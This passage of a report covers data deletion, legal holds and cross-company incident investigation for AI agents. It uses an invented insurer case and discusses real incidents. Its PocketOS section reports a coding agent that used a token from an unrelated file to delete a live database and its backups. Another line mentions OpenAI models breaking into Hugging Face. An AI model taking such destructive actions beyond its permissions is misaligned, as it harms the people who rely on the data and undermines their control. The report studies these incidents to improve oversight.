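| About 30 | The deadline for replying | Backups, logs | – |
| 38 | The last backup with the note expires | Logs | Google Cloud's terms allow up to 180 days to complete a deletion |
| 93 | The last log entry with the accusation expires | Nowhere in these stores | OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default; Anthropic keeps content for 30 days for its most capable models |

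The insurer can reply on time, but it can't truthfully say on day 30 that the data are gone. It should tell the customer which copies remain, who can read them, and when they will expire. A model provider with a 30-day limit would delete its last monitoring copy by day 33. If the retrieval-store host took the full 180 days that Google Cloud allows itself, the final copy would last until day 190.

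Day 93 falls just after even the extended deadline of three months. But Article 12(3) sets that deadline for informing the customer, and the duty to erase has no fixed number of days, so the deletion isn't automatically late. Regulators haven't settled how long a backup may keep the data, and the EDPB is considering guidance. The insurer would find 90 days easier to defend for logs that only three security engineers can open than for logs that every claims handler can search.

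Restoring a backup can bring back deleted data. Suppose the retrieval store fails on day 20 and its host restores the copy from day 9, which still contains the note. New backups will then include the note too. If somebody notices on day 60 and deletes it again, the last of those backups will expire on day 88 instead of day 38. If the host had kept a list of deletions, it could have removed the note again before reopening the store.

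The insurer could finish deleting personal data much sooner if it kept logs for only 30 days. But it needed records of a session more than two months old to find where the accusation came from. If a customer complained after the 30 days, the insurer would already have deleted the evidence of its mistake.

### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

A court can also forbid deletion. A legal hold is a duty to keep records that may be evidence in a legal case. In the United States, it usually begins as soon as a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The best-known AI example comes from *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023.

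The *Times* and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They suspected that people who used it to get around paywalls were more likely to delete their chats. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

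The order affected most ChatGPT users and many companies that used the models through OpenAI's API. It didn't cover the enterprise version of ChatGPT or companies with a zero data retention agreement, because OpenAI either had no logs to preserve for these customers or had agreed to different terms with them. OpenAI argued that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

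The parties later agreed to end the arrangement, and Judge Wang approved this on 9 October 2025. OpenAI no longer had to save data deleted after 26 September, about four and a half months after the order began. It still had to keep what it had already saved, and to preserve data from accounts that the publishers identified. The publishers then sought a sample of ordinary chat logs. In January 2026 Judge Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

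The order affected huge numbers of people who had nothing to do with the newspapers. If the insurer had been using the ordinary service, its customer's accusation could have stayed in OpenAI's archive because of a dispute about journalism to which neither she nor the insurer was a party.

It is unclear whether European law allows a company to comply with such an order. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, so an American order doesn't qualify by itself. The exception for legal claims may apply, but only to data necessary for the claim, and it is hard to see why a copyright case would need everyone's deleted chats. The sample of 20 million suggests that the publishers could pursue their claims with a small part of the data.

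The insurer can't prevent a legal hold on a vendor, but it can limit the effect. Its contract should require the vendor to report any hold that covers the insurer's data, unless the law forbids this, and to keep the held data separate from working systems. Zero data retention gives stronger protection, but it also removes evidence.

### Keeping evidence after deletion

The insurer will often have to preserve evidence for its own dispute with the customer. One complete copy of the context from the day of the referral, with the records showing where each item came from, would usually be enough for that, so the accusation doesn't need to stay in six companies' systems.

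The insurer should move that copy to a restricted archive that neither the agent nor the claims staff can search. It should name the few people who may open the archive, log each time they do, and set a deletion date based on the time limit for bringing a claim. The EDPB recommends restricting or segregating data when a company lawfully refuses to erase them, and found that some companies do neither. Once the archive is ready, the vendors can delete their copies without waiting for the dispute to end.

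Redaction can reduce what goes into the archive. The context may contain the other woman's fraud record, a witness's telephone number and the customer's photographs, none of which fully explains the referral. The insurer can replace the other woman's name with "person B" and still show that the clerk confused two people. But it shouldn't paraphrase the accusation, because the difference between "possible fraud" and "history of fraud" may decide the case. Redaction also doesn't make the archive anonymous, since the insurer knows whose claim it is.

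If the insurer needs to prove only that a document existed and hasn't changed, it can delete the text and keep a fingerprint of it, calculated with a secret random value. Later, anyone who has both the text and the secret value can check them against the fingerprint. The insurer could give both to the customer before deleting its own copies. She would then control the evidence and could use it if she sued. If she also deleted them, the fingerprint left in the log would reveal practically nothing. Nobody can tell from a fingerprint alone why the agent referred her claim, so this method suits routine records better than the disputed step.

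She should have a say. Some people would accept a locked archive for two years if it helped them win compensation, while others would rather have the accusation deleted immediately. If she wants it deleted while the insurer still needs it for its defence, the exception for legal claims probably favours the insurer, but only for the archived copy.

### California's single request to data brokers

California residents can send a single deletion request to hundreds of data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. The Delete Act of 2023 requires brokers to register with the state each year and process requests from its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). Residents have been able to submit requests since January 2026, and brokers had to start processing them on 1 August.

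The platform converts details such as an email address into a hash, a fingerprint like those used in tamper-evident logs. Brokers download the hashed requests, hash their own records the same way and look for matches, as CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains. A broker that finds no match doesn't learn who made the request. Brokers that find a match have 45 days to delete the data, and a new law shortens the cycle to 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

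Each broker then reports the result as deleted, opted out of sale, exempt, or not found, according to PPC Land's *California approves regulations for data broker deletion platform*. If one identifier matches several people, the broker stops selling all their data but deletes none of it. This cautious rule prevents a broker from erasing the wrong person's record because of the same confusion that began the customer's trouble.

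The request also remains in force. Brokers have to keep a suppression list and check new data against it, so a deleted profile shouldn't return when a broker next buys data. *California DROP Starts August 1 with Ongoing Deletion Duties*, a summary by the compliance company Kaamel, adds that brokers must pass instructions to their service providers and contractors.

Participation has grown quickly. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *ICYMI* (2026) reported more than 475,000 requests by mid-August. By early October the number was above 550,000, and CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) says that at least one broker had deleted data for 99% of users, and at least 100 brokers had done so for 70%. In late November the agency reported over 600,000 users, with an average of more than 200 deletions each. That makes at least 120 million deletions and means that roughly a third of the 650 or so registered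 brokers had deleted the average user's data. The others had no match, claimed an exemption, opted the user out or hadn't yet reported.

These numbers come from the brokers. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a privacy company's blog, notes that the state's October announcement referred to profiles "reported deleted". Independent audits begin only in 2028, according to the slides *From Legislation to Reality Previewing Automated Delete Requests*. In June, The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked volunteers to help test whether brokers comply. The results of such a test would be better evidence than the brokers' reports.

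The registry isn't fully reliable either. CalPrivacy warns in *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) that some brokers have filed incorrect information, and a broker that never registers receives no deletion requests. The penalties are substantial, though. A broker can be fined $200 per day for each person whose data it fails to delete, so ignoring 600,000 valid requests could in theory cost $120 million a day.

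The insurer could send every vendor a deletion request with the same number and require one of a few standard answers by a fixed date. An answer of "not found" would be useful because the insurer would know the vendor had looked. A standard format would let a small tool-server operator automate its reply. The insurer doesn't need a state registry for this, since it should already have a list of its vendors. A customer might need one if their data reached an unknown company through someone else's agent.

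Matching would be much less dependable because a passage in an agent's memory may describe the customer without the email address or telephone number that a broker's profile usually contains. The suppression list would also need a different design. A Californian who uses the platform wants the broker to stop holding data about her, but the insurer's customer still wants her policy, her claim and a payment for the car door. Her vendors would have to keep her records and recognize one false statement whenever it returned, however it was worded.

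## Reporting and investigating an incident across company lines

When the customer complains, the insurer doesn't yet know that a clerk confused two women. For all it knows, someone planted the fraud note, in which case other customers' files could also be false and the insurer may have to alert regulators within hours. It has to start investigating before it knows how serious the problem is, because six vendors hold the evidence and might delete it during routine maintenance.

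### The investigation in order

The insurer first has the agent platform stop the agent from starting tasks, sending messages and making payments. Claims handlers take over its work. Switching everything off could destroy evidence, because a restart may clear the contexts of unfinished tasks. The memory service may also keep merging records after the agent has stopped. So the platform should save the open contexts, permissions and tool descriptions, and the memory service should suspend merging and deletion. For high-risk systems, Article 73(6) of the AI Act requires a provider investigating a serious incident to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

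The insurer also asks every vendor to preserve its records, starting with the tool server, which deletes them after seven days. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the evidence that investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. A vendor told only to "keep the logs" might save the activity logs and lose the rest, so the request should list the model version, the memory service's summarizing settings and the tool descriptions in use that day, along with the trace identifiers and the period covered. If a lawsuit is likely, a legal hold may require preserving the same records.

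The next step is to revoke the credentials, the keys and tokens that let the platform into each vendor's service, because an attacker who planted the note may have stolen one. Normally only the company that issued a credential can revoke it, so several companies have to act. If the platform uses one key at the tool server for all its customers, revoking it also stops other insurers' claims. The vendors should save a record of each credential's recent use before they revoke it, unless the attacker is still active, in which case speed matters more. The investigators need separate read-only access, or revoking the credentials will lock them out too.

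An employee of the insurer, or an outside forensic firm, then builds one timeline from everyone's records. The vendors' clocks disagree, but the investigator can estimate the difference from exchanges that both sides logged. Suppose the platform logged a memory request at 10:00:05 and the reply at 10:00:07, while the memory service logged the same request at 10:00:09. The memory service's clock must be two to four seconds ahead of the platform's. Each entry should identify the company that supplied it and whether the event was recorded or inferred.

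With the timeline in place, the investigators can test competing causes. One method is a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works back through the combinations of events that could have produced it. For the fraud referral, a simple tree is:

referral = (note retrieved OR summary retrieved) AND model finds it suspicious AND nobody checks first

The tree has two routes to the referral, so correcting the claim file closes only one. Having a person check each claim before the agent refers it would close both. But the tree treats each cause as either present or absent, so the insurer still needs multiple reruns to measure how much the duplicate mention mattered. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models inferred candidate causes from incident reports to build such trees. That could save time, but somebody still has to check each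 candidate cause against the records.

The retrieval-store host has the best evidence on whether the note was a mistake or an attack. An edit from a clerk's usual account and a real fraud record for a woman of the same name suggest a mistake, while the same wording in several unrelated files suggests an attack. The insurer should also check whether referrals rose when the model provider introduced a new version, since a clerk's carelessness and a model more likely to make referrals could both have contributed.

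The insurer sends the draft findings to all six vendors and gives them a fixed time, perhaps ten working days, to correct factual errors. If a vendor still disagrees about the cause, the insurer should attach the vendor's objection to the findings, because bargaining until nobody objects tends to leave findings with very little content. The customer then receives an account of her own case, and the other woman should hear that her fraud record ended up in a stranger's file. Other deployers need to know if the memory service drops phrases such as "not confirmed". Only the memory service knows who they are, so its contract should require it to tell them.

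### If a vendor refuses to cooperate

If a company refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the damage depends on whether another company has a copy of the records. If the tool server's operator refuses, the platform still has the request it sent and the estimate it received. If the model provider refuses, the platform has the context, but the insurer may not be able to rerun the step on the model version that made the decision. A refusal by the memory service does the most harm, because the summarizing happened inside that company and nobody else recorded it.

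The law gives the insurer some help. Under Article 28(3)(f) of the GDPR, processors must help the controller with security and breach reporting. DORA requires technology providers to promise in their contracts with financial companies that they will help with incidents, either free or at a price fixed in advance.

A regulator or a court could order a vendor to produce records, but probably not within seven days. Tamper-evident logs don't solve this either. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that companies need a separate arrangement for storing and disclosing the records. The insurer should therefore list in its findings what the vendor withheld and what remains unknown. It shouldn't treat the refusal as proof of fault, since a small company may be hiding only that it kept no logs.

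### Four laws and their deadlines

The insurer has to report before it can finish this investigation, because the first reports are due within hours. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, mainly covers medium and large companies in listed sectors, including cloud computing. DORA replaces NIS2's reporting rules for financial companies.

| Law | Who reports to whom | What they must report | Deadlines |
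|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33(1) | Controller to data protection authority | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware; missing details can follow |
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Processor to controller | Any personal data breach | "Without undue delay", with no fixed number of hours |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Covered company to national cybersecurity authority or response team | A significant incident | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
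| DORA, Article 19 | Financial company to its financial regulator | A major technology incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying it as major and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware; second report 72 hours after the first; final report a month after the second |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to market surveillance authority | A serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

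The clerk's mistake may trigger none of these duties. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security, and attaching a record to the wrong file is arguably just an inaccuracy. One delayed claim is far too small to be a major incident under DORA. If an attacker altered the file, the insurer has a breach that it probably has to report, because a false accusation of fraud can do real harm.

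Article 73 will matter in practice from December 2027. It requires the provider to investigate, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that providers have no specific duty to report the result. DORA is stricter on this point because its final report must include the root cause.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting a data breach from 72 to 96 hours and requiring a report only when the breach is likely to put people at high risk, according to CMS's *The EU's digital omnibus*. A company would file one report through a single EU portal, which would pass it on to the relevant authorities under five sets of rules, including the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA but not the AI Act.

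In October 2026 the member states agreed on a different design, with an entry point in each country and an EU-level information point. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026), so the 72-hour deadline still applies. A lawyer at White & Case (2026) expected even the original portal to have limited impact, because a single incident can also trigger duties under laws the portal doesn't cover. The insurer would save some paperwork, but its vendors wouldn't tell it about an incident any sooner.

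### When the smallest vendor finds the fault

Suppose a three-person company runs the tool server for repair estimates. On a Friday morning, its engineer discovers that an intruder has been reading repair requests, including some in which the model mentioned customers' fraud histories. The agent platform hired this company, so the insurer learns of the breach through the platform.

| Time | Event | Effect on the deadlines |
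|---|---|---|
| Friday, 9:00 | The engineer finds the intrusion | The company is too small for NIS2, but as a processor it must pass the news on without undue delay |
| Monday, 9:00 | The company tells the platform | If NIS2 covers the platform and the incident is significant for its service, its early warning is due by Tuesday, 9:00 |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | The platform tells the insurer | The insurer's GDPR and DORA deadlines start to run |
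| Tuesday, 15:00 | The insurer classifies the incident as major | Its first DORA notice is due by 19:00 |
| Friday, 9:00 | – | Its GDPR notice is due |
| Friday, 19:00 | – | Its second DORA report is due, if it sent the first at 19:00 on Tuesday |

The EDPB considers a controller aware of a breach once its processor has reported it. The data protection authority might therefore not hear of the breach until a week after the engineer found the intrusion, even though the insurer met its deadline. The tool-server company's three days could count as undue delay, but the law sets no specific time limit for that report. If the contract required the company to tell the platform and the insurer within 24 hours, the insurer's GDPR deadline would be Tuesday at 9:00, three days earlier.

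If the intruder had seen only photographs that nobody could use to identify a customer, the GDPR would not require the company to tell anyone. The insurer would still want to know, because someone who can read requests may also be able to change prices or tool descriptions. Only the contract can require the company to report such an intrusion.

The platform might have to warn its cybersecurity authority before it knows which customers the intrusion affects. The companies should share an incident number immediately, so that each regulator can tell that the separate reports concern the same event.

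### How aviation investigates accidents

Aviation investigators have worked across company and national borders for decades. They follow international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which is maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The country where the accident happened normally leads. The country where the aircraft is registered and the countries where its operator, designer and manufacturer are based may each send a representative, who can bring advisers from the companies. The lead country should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents, and any proceedings to assign blame must be separate.

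Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board determines the probable cause of each accident and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. It relies heavily on the companies involved, through what it calls the party system.

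The investigator in charge invites organizations to join as parties if their employees or products were involved and they can supply technical experts. After an airline crash, these might be the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, takes part by law. Parties may not send lawyers, or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Their experts join groups on subjects such as engines or maintenance, each led by an NTSB employee, and help collect and check the facts. They don't take part in the board's analysis, though a party may submit proposed findings. Parties may not publish information from the investigation without permission. The board can subpoena evidence from a company that won't cooperate.

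Airliners also carry recorders built to survive a crash, and the NTSB takes possession of them after an accident. US law bars the board from releasing the cockpit audio and restricts when it may publish parts of the transcript. Those limits make it easier for pilots to accept constant recording at work. Bindschaedler and colleagues have built a recorder for agents. Employees who use an agent have similar reasons to worry about full logs, but no equivalent law protects them.

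US law also keeps the board's conclusions about probable cause out of lawsuits for damages, though courts can generally use the investigators' factual reports. Companies can therefore help find the cause without contributing to a conclusion that could be used against them in those lawsuits, and victims can still use the facts. Pilots and others who promptly report near misses usually escape discipline, which lets the industry learn from mistakes that harmed nobody.

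*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, recommends separating reporting from liability in AI too. It also stresses the separation between airlines, regulators and investigators. Without that separation, companies tend to suppress reports, or regulators politicize them. In the car-claim case, the insurer is both the operator and the lead investigator, so it has an obvious interest in finding the memory service at fault.

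### Companies that help investigate themselves

Critics of the party system object that companies facing lawsuits help gather the evidence about their own conduct, learn early what investigators know, and can steer attention toward others. Victims' families are not allowed to join as parties. RAND found in a 2000 study that the system created inherent conflicts of interest, and urged the NTSB to make more use of independent experts.

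The argument for letting interested parties take part in an NTSB investigation is that nobody else understands the equipment well enough. The NTSB can't employ a specialist on every engine, just as no public body could employ one on every memory service. The parties also have opposing interests. An airline has good reason to notice if the manufacturer leaves out a design fault, and the pilots' union will object if both blame the crew.

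The board can also remove a party that breaks the rules. In early 2011 it expelled American Airlines from the investigation of a runway overrun in Wyoming because the airline's technicians had downloaded data from a flight recorder before handing it over. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company published its own account of the cause, although Tesla said it had withdrawn on its own.

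The reply is convincing if the investigators can obtain evidence without the parties' consent and know enough to check it. With agents, the vendors would also have opposing interests. The platform could show that it passed on the summary unchanged, and the memory service could show that the claim file was already wrong. But the parties might share an interest in blaming the customer or the clerk, neither of whom is represented in the investigation. An independent expert would therefore be useful even in a small investigation.

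Even a strong investigator can't force anyone to act on its findings. After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB (2026) issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations. By September 2026, it considered the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). Publishing the recommendations at least let the public see that the FAA had not agreed to require a system that the board's chair said could have warned the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision.

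### The US Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States tried a looser version of this model for cybersecurity. A 2021 executive order created the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 with members from government and industry. It completed three reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, a hacking group called Lapsus$, and a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service.

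The board could not compel anyone to cooperate. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, and Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, credits the review with prompting Microsoft's chief executive to tell employees to put security first. Greene, who helped create the board and later sat on it, still wants it to have limited subpoena power because another company might refuse. He argues that companies are less likely to resist if they know the power exists.

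Greene calls the board's lack of visible independence perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. The board belonged to the Department of Homeland Security and reported through CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, which also helps companies during attacks. In late 2024, while the board was reviewing Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks, victims feared that whatever they told CISA would reach the board. Companies were more comfortable sharing sensitive information with criminal investigators and intelligence agencies. Board members from the technology industry also had to withdraw from many cases because of their connections. Greene therefore suggests adding temporary voting members for each review.

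In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board before they could finish the telephone review. In its memo, the Department of Homeland Security cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that the department also dismissed its AI Safety and Security Board. The executive order remained in force, so the administration could have appointed new members to the review board. By July 2026 it had not done so, and no successor had taken over the review board's work.

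*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, concludes that an investigative body needs a basis in statute. The NTSB has lasted about sixty years because Congress gave it duties and funding by law. But a statute protects the institution better than its members, because the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026.

### Proposals for investigating AI incidents

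The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, had about 1,600 entries by July 2026. In a post, the Canary Institute said it had found no sign that anyone with the power to demand answers had investigated any of them. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face that month, Congress had to improvise. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions for a planned subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

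Two bills introduced in July 2026 would expand incident reporting. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The report would need little more than the date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless later regulations required more. The department would have no investigators or subpoena power to follow up.

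The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, from Senator Mark Warner, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a voluntary incident database. NIST would identify the factors that caused each incident, using only public information and whatever companies chose to share. It would have to consult the developer or provider before publishing a safety incident. The bill would also create an AI Risk Board inside NIST, but the board's listed duties are to design evaluations and best practices and do not include investigating incidents.

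Other proposals would give outsiders better access or more freedom to publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside leading AI companies, with employee-level access and a right to publish. *The Law of Stop* (2026) objects that this would be voluntary and depend on a contract. It cites a report by the think tank The Future Society that recommends requiring access to incident data by law. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent foundation that would ask organizations who controls an AI system and publicly judge their answers. The foundation would not inspect models, and it would close after two years if no laboratory or fund took part.

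| Body or proposal | Access to evidence | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Can subpoena evidence | Separate agency with a basis in statute | Findings, recommendations and much of the evidence |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Voluntary | Part of a department, which could dismiss its members | Its three completed reviews |
| FRONTIER Act | Mandatory reports, no subpoenas | An official whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | Reports arrive through a confidential channel |
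| Warner's bill | Voluntary | NIST, a government agency | Anonymized database, after consulting the developer |
| Amodei's evaluators | Employee-level, by agreement | Outsiders, but working under contract | Right to publish |
| Foundation in *Who Can Say No?* | Answers from organizations that agree to take part | Private and independent | Public judgments and emergency statements |

None of the AI proposals meets all three tests, and most concentrate on model developers. An investigator with authority only over developers would reach one of the insurer's six vendors. The investigator could ask that developer why the model flagged the customer as suspicious, but couldn't make the memory service explain the summary or the tool server's operator hand over its log. A law that gave investigators access to incident data would have to cover every company that stores agent state, including small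 ones that never train a model.

No national body would investigate one delayed payment for a car door. Greene wants the Cyber Safety Review Board to take only incidents with serious consequences for the economy or security, and an AI board with a small staff would need a similar limit. But a memory service that records suspicions as facts could harm a few customers at each of several hundred deployers, and each deployer would see only its own few complaints. Warner's database could help, because it would accept reports from any company and link those about the same incident under one identifier. If an investigator with subpoena power used these linked reports to choose its cases, the insurer's complaint could help lead it to the memory service.

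## What incidents involving several companies have shown

The insurer's case is invented, but companies have already had to investigate incidents in which none of them held all the evidence. Five publicized cases from 2023 to 2026 are well enough documented to compare. The oldest, a theft of government email from Microsoft's cloud, involved no agent, but it changed which logs cloud customers receive. In two of the later cases, attackers stole tokens that connected an AI assistant to customers' accounts, and in the other two the agents did the damage themselves.

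### Government email stolen from Microsoft, 2023

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators linked to the Chinese government, read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, and the group stole about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. It had obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to create proof that a user has logged in. Because of a flaw in how Microsoft checked that proof, the group could use the key to open almost any mailbox in the service.

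According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, on 15 June, a month after the earliest known access. Its security team had written its own alert based on a log of mailbox access. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a more expensive licence, which the department had bought. The alert had given false alarms before, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day.

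From then on the investigation depended on Microsoft, the only company that could identify most of the other victims. It told the Commerce Department on 23 June, a week after the State Department's call, and began warning individuals around 4 July. Federal agencies also sent warnings, and the board found that these separate efforts had "varying degrees of success".

Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses and was still investigating them nine months later. In September 2023 it published a blog post saying that the group had most probably got the key from a file that one of Microsoft's systems saved after a crash. It soon realized that it had no evidence the key had ever been in such a file. It told the board this in November but corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. Customers could not check the first explanation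 because Microsoft held all the relevant records. It is also uncertain when the access began, because Microsoft normally kept the logs for 30 days, and records of any earlier access might have been gone by the time the State Department called.

About a week after disclosing the intrusion, and after talks with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, Microsoft announced that customers on its standard licence would get the detailed email logs and more than 30 other kinds of log data at no extra cost. It also extended the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. The change began to reach all US federal agencies in February 2024. The board recommended that every cloud provider include such logs by default at no extra charge. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, board member Robert Joyce (2024) credited Microsoft with a significant effort to improve its basic security.

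A company that sells agent memory or an agent platform could easily repeat the old arrangement by charging extra for detailed logs. The insurer should check which logs its licence includes before signing, because upgrading after an incident won't recover logs the vendor never kept.

### Tokens stolen from the Drift chat agent, 2025

Drift is a chat agent for company websites, sold by the software firm Salesloft. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, the service where they keep their customer records, so that it could look people up and save conversations. For each company, Drift held a token that gave it access to the company's Salesforce account. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from those accounts. Google's threat intelligence team estimated that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected, including the security companies Cloudflare,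 Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the copying began. The attackers' requests had come through an application that each customer had approved, so they were hard to distinguish from Drift's ordinary requests. Cloudflare reported that the two companies contacted it on 23 August. It then found that the attackers had copied the text of its customer support cases, into which some customers had pasted passwords and keys. It searched the text for anything an attacker could use, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them, and notified its customers on 2 September.

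No company could have investigated the attack alone. Salesloft could investigate how the attackers had obtained the tokens, and Salesforce's logs showed what they had copied. Only the customers themselves could work out what their copied text contained and who else was now at risk. The attackers had deleted the records of their export jobs, but Google reported that the underlying logs were intact.

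The first warnings were also too narrow. On 26 August Google described a theft from Salesforce accounts. Two days later it reported that the attackers had also taken tokens for other services connected to Drift, and had used some to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to assume that every token Drift held had been stolen. A company that acted only on the first warning would have left the other tokens working for two more days.

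Mandiant, a security firm hired by Salesloft, traced the attack to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. The attackers had been in that account at times between March and June, and later reached Drift's cloud systems, where they took the tokens. In its published findings, Salesloft did not explain how they first got into the GitHub account. It took Drift offline on 5 September while it strengthened the product's security.

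At least one customer had protected itself in advance. Okta, which sells login services, reported that someone tried to use a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted such connections only from approved internet addresses. The insurer could set the same limit on its agent platform's access to the memory service. This would cost little and would work even if the insurer never learned that someone had stolen the token.

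### A production database deleted by a coding agent, 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the incident to 24 April 2026. A Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a test version of the software when it hit a login problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. Using a token it found in an unrelated file, it deleted the live database and the backups stored in the same place within nine seconds.

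PocketOS noticed almost at once that its data was gone. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, says he told Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, in a public post. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

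*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the host also keeps off-site copies in case of a disaster, whether or not the customer sets up backups. The deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on its screen. So for those three days PocketOS believed it had lost the data, and only Railway could find out that it was recoverable.

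The two companies still describe the token differently. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything, and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token had far more power than it needed for its job of managing web addresses. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

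It is less clear why the agent deleted anything. When Crane asked it, the model wrote a long confession listing the rules it had broken. He gives this confession too much weight by treating it as the agent's own testimony. A model produces such an explanation after the event, in the same way as any other text, so it may sound right without describing what led to the action. Railway's record of the request is much better evidence, but only of what the agent did.

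Railway has since changed its service so that a deletion ordered by software takes effect after 48 hours and can be undone until then, as was already true of deletions made on its website. It also delays the deletion of backups. These changes clearly help customers like PocketOS, but when the insurer handles an erasure request, it should ask its retrieval-store host about off-site disaster copies as well as ordinary backups.

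### The breach of Mittwald's MCP server, 2026

Mittwald hosts websites, mostly for web agencies in German-speaking countries. It ran an MCP server that let customers manage their sites through an AI assistant. On 27 October 2026, an attacker used a flaw in that server to read session tokens, which keep users logged in. Each token gave access to every project its owner could reach, and the attacker compromised 56 customer projects.

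Mittwald noticed unusual activity on 4 November, after eight days, and switched the server off. It brought in outside forensic experts and informed the authorities the next day, according to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026). On 7 November its managing director published a day-by-day timeline. The attacker had opened test accounts and behaved like an ordinary customer beforehand, which helps explain the delay. The real customers were even less able to notice, because the attacker was using their own rights.

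Many of the people affected had no contract with Mittwald. A bakery might have hired an agency to build its website, and the agency might have connected an assistant to its hosting account. Mittwald emailed the customers who had used the MCP server and told them to inform everyone else with access to their projects. It also gave agencies templates for notifying their own clients (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mittwald*). The insurer could ask its vendors to do the same. An agency with thirty clients can send a prepared notice in an hour, but might need days to work out what happened and how to describe it.

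By mid-November Mittwald had not said what the flaw was. Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that it is unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in one of the open-source libraries used to build MCP servers. If it was in a library, every operator that uses the library may have the same flaw, and Mittwald is the company best able to warn them.

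Mittwald also believes that the attacker used AI tools, because only seconds passed between some steps in its logs. Ordinary scripts are that fast too, and when Martin asked the company to distinguish AI tools from scripts, it did not immediately respond.

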